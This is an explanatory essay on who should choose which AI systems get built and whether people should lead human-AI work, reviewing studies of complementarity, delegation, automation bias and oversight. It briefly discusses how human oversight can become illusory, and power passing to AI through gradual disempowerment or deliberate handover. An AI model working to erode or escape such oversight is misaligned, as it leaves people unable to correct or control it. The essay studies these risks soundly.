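# Who should decide which AI systems are built, and should humans lead when people and AI work together?

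## What does it mean to decide what is built, and to lead?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces predictions, text, recommendations or actions, usually after training on large amounts of data. Its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it and decides whether to release it. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a human-AI partnership, people and an AI system work on the same task or decision.

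Writers on AI often claim both that humans should lead when people and AI work together and that humans should choose which AI systems get built. *AI in the Loop* (2022), an interview published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contains both claims. In it, Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine, argues that human control should be the default, and prefers a doctor with a useful AI assistant to a machine that makes the diagnosis. By the end, the interview has moved on to whether society needs to stop people from building and using AI systems inappropriately. This is a separate question, because a doctor can have authority over a tool without having decided that it should exist or what it should do.

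### The choices behind a system

"Deciding what is built" covers a long series of choices, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) sets out in order. The first, authorisation, is whether anyone should build an AI system for a given use at all. If so, the developer collects data, arranges for people to label it, and picks a model design, which affects how well anyone can later explain the system's outputs. The developer also sets a training objective, the quantity the system is trained to raise or lower. This objective determines how the system trades accuracy against cost, safety or fairness. Many models then undergo fine-tuning, further training that adjusts their behaviour towards particular values. Someone must judge whether the result is good enough to release. After release, the developer or a customer can still change which sources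 the system consults and which principles constrain its answers.

Deciding what is built mostly means deciding whether to build an AI system, what purpose it should serve, what abilities and values it should have, whether to release it, and for what uses. A small number of people now make most of these decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues describe conditional authorisation, in which the people affected by an AI system agree in advance on measures and thresholds that the finished system must meet. They might accept software that filters job applications, for instance, only if tests show that its bias is low enough. Bachmann and colleagues also argue that each new use needs its own authorisation, because companies often repurpose AI systems. That rule would be hard to meet for a frontier system, whose customers find uses that nobody listed beforehand.

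The developer also chooses how much the system does without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this as a design decision separate from capability. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing the web or running code. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

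### Four roles in a partnership

Leading here means setting the goal, dividing the work and having the final say, including the power to stop the work. A person can hold some of these powers without the others, so it helps to treat them as separate roles and to distinguish approving each result from being able to stop the work.

Feng and colleagues show how a user can have some of these roles without the others. They imagine one agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the part the user plays. As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the analysis, and can take over at any time. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and can pause the agent, but may have no way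 to edit its output directly. An approver mostly gives or withholds consent. An observer watches and can switch the agent off. In all five cases the user sets the overall goal by making the request, but the user's part in dividing the work shrinks from case to case, and then so does their part in approving the results. The observer, who made the request and can switch the agent off, still has two of the four roles, but it would be a stretch to say that the observer leads.

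People usually discuss this in terms of humans being "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training. People who use the phrase therefore often mean different things by it.

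*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer definition, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the outcome. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. It illustrates the difference with an older ten-point scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but a distracted supervisor blocks the action at level five and lets it through at level six.

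A person "in the loop" approves each result, and a person "on the loop" can stop the system. Neither phrase covers setting the goal or dividing the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development and governance. That is reasonable, because people can influence a system at all those points. The narrower usage is more useful here, though, because the wider one makes it hard to say that a person is in charge of the work but had no part in the design.

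Someone who must approve every decision is in the loop by the definition above, even if they click "approve" without looking and so oversee nothing. Baum and Laux point out that European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so on its wording a perfunctory human check might be enough to satisfy it. The EU's AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which calls for a person prepared and able to step in.

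Oversight means watching an AI system's work with the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. If an organisation provides neither, it creates an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for harm but can't prevent it. Leading involves more than good oversight, because a person can oversee work well without having chosen its goal.

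### Leading a task and governing a society

All four roles concern a particular piece of work, whereas governing a society means setting the rules and priorities that bind everyone, including people who never use the system.

Automatic emergency braking shows the difference. The car brakes too quickly for any driver to intervene, so no human leads at that moment. But Baum and Laux point out that a person may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. Legislators who set such a range govern emergency braking without performing or approving any of it. A society can delegate many tasks this way and keep its authority over the rules.

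People could also lose authority over society's direction while still leading most tasks. One route is a handover, the deliberate transfer of that authority to AI systems, which AI executives argued about in public in November 2026. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any single takeover. This could happen even if a manager were fully in charge each time and approved every replacement.

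### Legitimacy, acceptance and good results

Decisions about what to build give some people power over others, which raises the question of what entitles them to it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) examine this question for systems that automate decisions about people, such as bail, loans or university admissions. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, the official who uses a risk score has power, and so do the specialists and firms who designed it. Their example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting risk in pretrial detention, which gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

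The philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about any power: who may hold it, how they must exercise it, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns who may hold power. Democratic legitimacy is one kind, in which the right to make binding decisions comes from being authorised by, and accountable to, the people bound by them.

Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people can be wrong, and cite Enron and Volkswagen, which both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They think mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because outsiders often cannot inspect them and people rarely re-examine an institution that has become part of daily life. Public acceptance still matters in practice, since a system that the public rejects may not survive. But a poll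 showing that people like an AI product is only evidence of what they believe, and does not give the product's maker a right to decide for them.

In their view, good results do not confer that right either. Suppose you invest brilliantly and care about a friend who wastes money. You would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but you are not entitled to take them over. Similarly, fairness, accuracy and expertise affect how well someone uses power, but do not settle whether that person should have it. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, disagree and tie the legitimacy of power to its results, compared with those of the feasible alternatives. The friend example shows that being better at making a decision does not by itself give someone the right to make it. But it does not fully answer these philosophers, because the money belongs to the friend.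 A choice about which AI systems to build affects many people at once, and none of them has the same prior claim to make it.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that AI can be democratically authorised without voters choosing model designs, and they use insurance as an example. Legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are unlawful, but leave insurers to set each premium. Public bodies could likewise decide who may build AI systems and within what limits, and leave the technical work to experts. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that this does not promise better or fairer outcomes, and that real democracies fall short of giving everyone equal influence, so legitimacy comes in degrees.

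### A hospital buys a diagnostic AI

Suppose, in a case adapted from Gaube and colleagues, that a hospital buys software to look for bleeding in brain scans. The software highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of bleeding in each scan. The hospital's doctors decide which patients to scan, when to consult the software, what the diagnosis is and whether to switch the software off. They hold all four roles and have the final say on every patient.

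The developer nevertheless made choices that affect every patient, such as the probability at which the software raises an alert. A low threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms, so choosing it means judging how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed bleed. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes such a choice for chest X-rays. The researchers lowered the threshold until detecting another percentage point of disease would have raised the alert rate by more than one percentage point. Their own experts chose this rule by consensus. It is reasonable, but a patient who fears a missed tumour might prefer another. Such differences in preference matter even more when systems recommend treatment. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most such algorithms favour the treatment that maximises life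 expectancy, while some patients would rather have less pain.

Could the doctors' final say make up for a choice of this kind? *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The manufacturer had trained the system to predict each patient's future medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Because the system predicted costs accurately, it underrated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared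 with 3.8 for White patients.

Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions, regardless of the original score, would have given 29.2%. The simulations left out administrative factors that also affect enrolment, so they do not isolate the doctors' judgement exactly, but a different training target would have changed the share of Black patients far more than the doctors did. Neither the doctors nor the patients had chosen the target, a choice the researchers call "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a predictive algorithm.

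The reverse arrangement exists too. In the United States, an algorithm ranks the patients waiting for a kidney, who numbered about 115,000 in 2020 (Stanford HAI, *Evolution of an Algorithm*). A surgeon can turn down an offered kidney, but no doctor decides who comes first. However, an unusually broad group wrote the ranking rules. According to The Living Library's summary of David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked them out between 2004 and 2014. People with a stake in the outcome therefore helped choose the system, though not through a public vote.

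In other cases, people neither lead the task nor choose the system. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that files reports on normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist.

| | The public chose the system | The public did not choose the system |
|---|---|---|
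| **People lead the task** | Doctors make every diagnosis, using software whose purpose and error rates a publicly accountable body set (hypothetical) | The hospital's doctors make every diagnosis, using software whose aims the developer set |
| **People do not lead the task** | An algorithm ranks kidney patients under rules that patients and doctors helped to write | Vara's software reports normal breast screens on its own |

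The columns are less sharply divided than the rows. Vara's software needed certification under laws that elected legislators passed. By the reasoning about insurers, this gives the software some democratic authorisation, even though no public body chose what the company should build.

Still, neither claim implies the other. Someone can insist that doctors always have the final say but let companies choose the tools, or want the public to decide which tools exist but let some of them run unattended. But the claims interact in practice, because developers decide how much autonomy to design into a system. A hospital's doctors can lead only if its software lets them intervene.

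## Do people and AI work better together when a person leads?

One reason to want a person to lead is that the results should be better, because the AI adds speed and the person catches its mistakes. To test this, researchers need to measure how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together. If the pair does better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the AI has helped the people, who have made its answers worse. A more demanding result is complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either does alone.

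### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had made all three measurements and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size puts results from different tests on a common scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Vaccaro and colleagues used a version called Hedges' g, which also corrects a bias in the simpler measure. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, an effect size of −0.23 means scoring 2.3 points lower.

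On average, the pairs scored 0.23 below the better partner working alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 above people working alone. So the AI usually helped the people, but anyone who only wanted the best score would have done better, on average, to use the stronger partner alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such a gain are more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner. But using the stronger partner alone requires knowing which one is stronger, and an organisation trying out a new system may not know.

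The average combines two opposite results. The pair beat both the people and the AI working alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these findings are mostly about one of the four roles, approving each result. They don't compare human leaders with AI leaders, because the AI was in charge in hardly any of the experiments.

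The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with a lot of routine work, so each partner has something to be good at. In most of the decision tasks, both partners answered the whole question and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average effect was a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

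These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. About 98% of the variation among the results comes from something other than sampling error, and the type of task and the partners' relative strength explain only some of it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate frontier models and that many used simple classifiers. Newer models are stronger, so the AI is the better partner on more tasks, and on those tasks the pair tends to do worse than the AI alone. They cite a 2024 study of medical diagnosis that fits this pattern. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

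### When a final say improves the result

A little arithmetic shows why the stronger partner matters so much. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and a person reviews all its answers. The person corrects a share c of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrides a share w of its right answers. The pair is then right with probability

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The first term covers the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers the errors that the person fixes. The AI alone is right with probability p, so the final say improves accuracy only if

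(1 − p)c > pw, or equivalently c/w > p/(1 − p)

| How often the AI is right | c/w must exceed | If the person corrects half the errors, w must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

An AI that is right 80% of the time gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a person reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who improved results last year can therefore make them worse this year, without becoming less careful, because the AI has become more accurate.

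Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that is a good test case because the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks, which puts the threshold for c/w at about 2.7 in both. The interface and the pool of participants were also the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

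This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If an uncorrected AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold for an AI that is right 95% of the time drops from 19 to 1.9. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which counts against human review.

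Reviewers can err by trusting AI too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong, lowers c, while too little trust raises w. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Reviewers need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, because telling them to trust AI more, or to trust it less, fixes one problem at the risk of worsening the other.

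People might learn this with practice, but most of the experiments gave them little chance to. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 items in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with an effect of +0.30 when participants also got feedback, and −0.31 when they did not. A plausible reading is that explanations make people more likely to believe the AI, but people need feedback to learn whether they should.

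The evidence is suggestive. The interval around +0.30 includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so another difference between the studies could explain the result. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that experienced professionals would do as badly as volunteers do in their first half hour with a system. How much professionals learn will depend on their work. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from late or noisy feedback, and a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

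### Choosing which cases a person decides

A person doesn't have to review every case. The formula also applies to any subset of cases, with p as the AI's accuracy on that subset, so a person can add the most where the AI is least accurate. But someone then has to pick those cases, and that is part of dividing the work, another of the four roles.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested whether people or an AI were better at deciding when to hand work to the other. An earlier version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), describes the set-up. Across two main studies, 902 participants worked with one of the best image classifiers of its time to label photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten possible labels for each. In one arrangement, people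 could hand images to the AI, and in the other, the AI could hand images to people. The pair did better than the AI alone only when the AI decided what to hand over, and this held even when the people were not very good at the task.

A simple rule for delegating well is to do the task yourself if you are sure of the answer and hand it over if you aren't. Handing over an image that you would have got wrong anyway cannot lower your accuracy. The AI could apply this rule easily because it gave each label a score that works as an estimate of its chance of being right. The participants had to judge for themselves what they knew, an ability that Fügener and colleagues call metaknowledge, and they did this poorly. People who misjudge what they know keep images they will get wrong and hand over others they would have got right. The participants seemed to appreciate the AI's help, so dislike of AI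 was not the problem. When the researchers taught them the rule, they followed it diligently, but their results improved only slightly.

An image classifier's scores predicted its errors well enough for this to work, but it is less clear that a language model's scores do. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing tests covering general and specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered them. The researchers dropped one test on which the model was nearly perfect, used 40% of the remaining questions to tune rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, and kept 952 for the final comparison.

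On those 952 questions, the model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the participants scored 49.9%. The best rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. One of them took the human answer only when the people were confident and the model was not. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance. In any case, no person had the final say, because a computer applied the rules. Under every rule, the AI's answer stood for at least 93% of the questions.

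The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have scored about 78%. The actual rules missed most of this possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence did not help predict whether it was right, although human and AI errors differed most in two of those three tests. In one of them, people were slightly more accurate than the model. They noticed social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

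Xu and colleagues also looked at 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident. It was right on only 37.7% of them. By the formula, the threshold for c/w on these questions is just 0.6, so a reviewer could help even if the share of right answers they spoiled was larger than the share of errors they fixed. When participants saw the model's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. But most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The participants had mostly become better at adopting the model's right answers, but the pair needed someone to catch its wrong ones. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might do much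 better on specialist questions.

In another part of the study, the model broke each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people those on which its confidence was low. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it didn't help people detect deception. Given a conversation in which an AI offered gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, which was what mattered. A system that divides up a task can leave out the question the task was meant to answer, and a person who sees only the smaller questions has no way to notice.

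*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a simpler task. A language model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair succeeded if either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model chose which. The model saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area nearby. Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. When the person's figure was two steps closer to the exit, these three gave the person the first move 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. When it was no closer, they almost always moved their own figure. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone and involved the person less often when the person's figure was closer to the exit than when both figures were equally close.

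This is decent evidence that a capable model can divide the work sensibly when the right division is easy to calculate. It is little evidence of how people in general would fare with such a model, because all four human players had co-written the paper. The study also didn't test a version in which the person allocated the turns, so it can't show that the models did this better than a person would. Whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also suggested which direction to go, though the person could ignore the suggestion.

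How well people delegate also depends on how the developer built the system. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that the most accurate AI is not always the best one to delegate to. People decide whether to hand over a task based on the features they can see. Suppose the users of a flight-booking agent always book their own business trips, because the right choice depends on company rules they know well. The developer should then improve the agent's choices for personal trips, even if its choices for business trips get worse. This would lower the agent's average score across all trips but give users better results. The user leads in the sense of deciding what to delegate, but the developer has to anticipate those decisions for this to work well.

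### Bargaining, advertising and breast screening

People seem to like keeping the final say even when they lose something by it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three rounds, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" proposed a move, which the player could change. A "coach" commented on the player's own plan. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On each turn, players could choose whether to use the help.

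When players were asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the advisor and 19% chose the delegate. But only the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gains. On a scale where 1 is the best possible total, groups without AI averaged 0.537. Access to the delegate added 0.084, while access to the advisor added 0.006. All three kinds of help used the same model, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what players did with its proposals. In the advisor rounds, accepted offers made with the AI's help created about 20% more value for the two traders than offers that players made on their own. But players often ignored or changed the AI's suggestions, so the group as a whole didn't benefit.

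The delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with the advisor or the coach less time to think and may have led them to make quick moves of their own. If the finding holds up, it suggests that people can do better by giving up one part of leading. Players with the delegate still decided when the AI would act for them, and gave up only approving each move.

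Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a task closer to office work. They paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write, edit and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit an ad, so the person had the final say. People working with the agent produced 50% more ads each than people in human pairs. Independent raters judged the text of the ads made with the agent better and the images worse. The wording of those ads was also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two groups' ads performed about equally well.

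The experiment can't test for complementarity because neither the people nor the AI worked alone. It also ran in October 2024 with GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. But it does show how people behave when they have a capable agent and are free to organise the work as they like. People working with the agent made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and a larger share of their messages was about the task. Among people working with the agent, those whose messages stuck to the task produced better ads. That could be because skilled people give clearer instructions, but it also fits the idea that a person can lead by directing the work while doing much less of it.

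*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest practical test, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer.

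This trial is good evidence for a partnership in which people keep the final say, and unlike most of the laboratory studies, it involved real patients. The AI also helped divide the work, because its risk score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so although radiologists did better with AI than without it, we don't know whether they did better than the AI would have done by itself. The comparison with AI alone is the one that matters for software like Vara's, which reports normal screens without a radiologist.

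Screening also shows that average accuracy can mislead. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has breast cancer, so a program that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. Taken literally, the formula would require a radiologist to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn the program's wrong answers as its right ones, even though the program would never find a cancer. The formula gives a sensible answer here only if it weights a missed cancer much more heavily than a false alarm.

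### Tasks without a known answer

In all these studies, the researchers decided in advance what counted as success. The photographs had correct labels, the maze had an exit, and the chips had fixed values. Without such a standard, there is no p to put into the formula. So the studies can show whether a person is good at approving results or dividing up work, but not whether a person should set the goal.

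Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what you want from being able to check whether you have got it, though people often lump the two together as human judgement. Someone who is bad at checking can still be the right person to decide. For example, a patient who can't judge a treatment plan can still say whether a longer life is worth more pain.

The bargaining game shows how easily a different goal can be mistaken for poor judgement. Zhu and colleagues report that people playing without AI tend to make cautious offers and prefer even trades, such as one chip for one chip, apparently because these seem fair. The researchers scored the groups on the total value they gained, so an even trade counted as a mistake if another trade would have gained more. If the players cared about fairness for its own sake, some of these apparent mistakes reflected a different goal. Players could still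 decide for themselves what made a good deal, even though the researchers set the value of each chip. Similarly, the think tank in the advertising experiment can decide whether it minds that its ads sound alike.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that people and AI can do only together, because they could include only tasks that each can do alone. Most of the experiments were short, but someone who leads a project for a year will often change the goal as results come in. A study that fixes the goal at the start cannot measure how well people do that, or how well an AI would.

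The case for giving a person the final say is therefore weakest on tasks with checkable answers where the AI is clearly more accurate and its errors are no worse than a person's. If an insurer found that an AI applied the terms of its policies to claims more accurately than its staff did, and that staff who reviewed the AI's decisions introduced more errors than they corrected, it would have a good reason to stop requiring staff to approve every claim. Those findings wouldn't show what the policies ought to cover.

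## Can people stay in charge of systems more capable than they are?

An insurer that lets an AI system decide claims still needs people who can tell whether it applies the policies as intended. They don't have to be as good as the AI at deciding claims, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A finance director who couldn't write accounting software can still notice that its totals don't match the bank balance. But many answers have no such check, and the people who review them may then have formal authority over the system without being able to tell when it is wrong.

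### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

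| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Accuracy on the 40 scans at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is an average of the other two, weighted by the shares of right and wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists would have done better than the supposed AI, and only slightly. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that real screening systems make far fewer mistakes and that no patient's care depended on these readings. The experiment is good evidence that experts can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

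A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. So part of the problem is that people defer to advice in general, as they did in hospitals long before AI. But one faulty AI system can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

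Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while for the other group the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

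The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about twice the overall gap. The course wasn't enough, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

A later trial showed that better design can reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw how accurate the model was on standard tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4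 to 13.9). But the case-by-case warnings help only if the other models catch the first model's errors, and physicians may find it just as hard to check whether they do.

### Too little skill, time or understanding

People who work with AI may get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI became routine there. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

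In two randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points, so patients may still be better off if their doctors always have the AI. Doctors' lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or someone has to notice that it is wrong.

Reviewers also need time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline answers. These were design workshops and did not test accuracy, but they illustrate an economic problem. Giving reviewers enough time to redo all the AI's work would use up most of the savings from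 using AI, so employers have a reason to give them less.

More time does not help a reviewer who can't follow the work. A doctor can check a suspicious spot that an AI system marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a language model's written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helped doctors in trials of detection but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, though that trial did not test the idea. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If this holds generally, people will defer most on the work that is furthest beyond them. Explanations from the system may not solve this, because they can be persuasive without reflecting how it reached its answer.

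Some failures are also invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor can discover that one alert was wrong, but measuring the error rate requires the records of many patients.

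### Blame without power

Organisations may still hold the reviewer responsible. Sánchez writes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

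Blaming the reviewer may not even work legally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A reviewer who has 15 seconds per case and doesn't know the system's error rate may lack several of these, and punishing that person would be unfair.

### What European law will require

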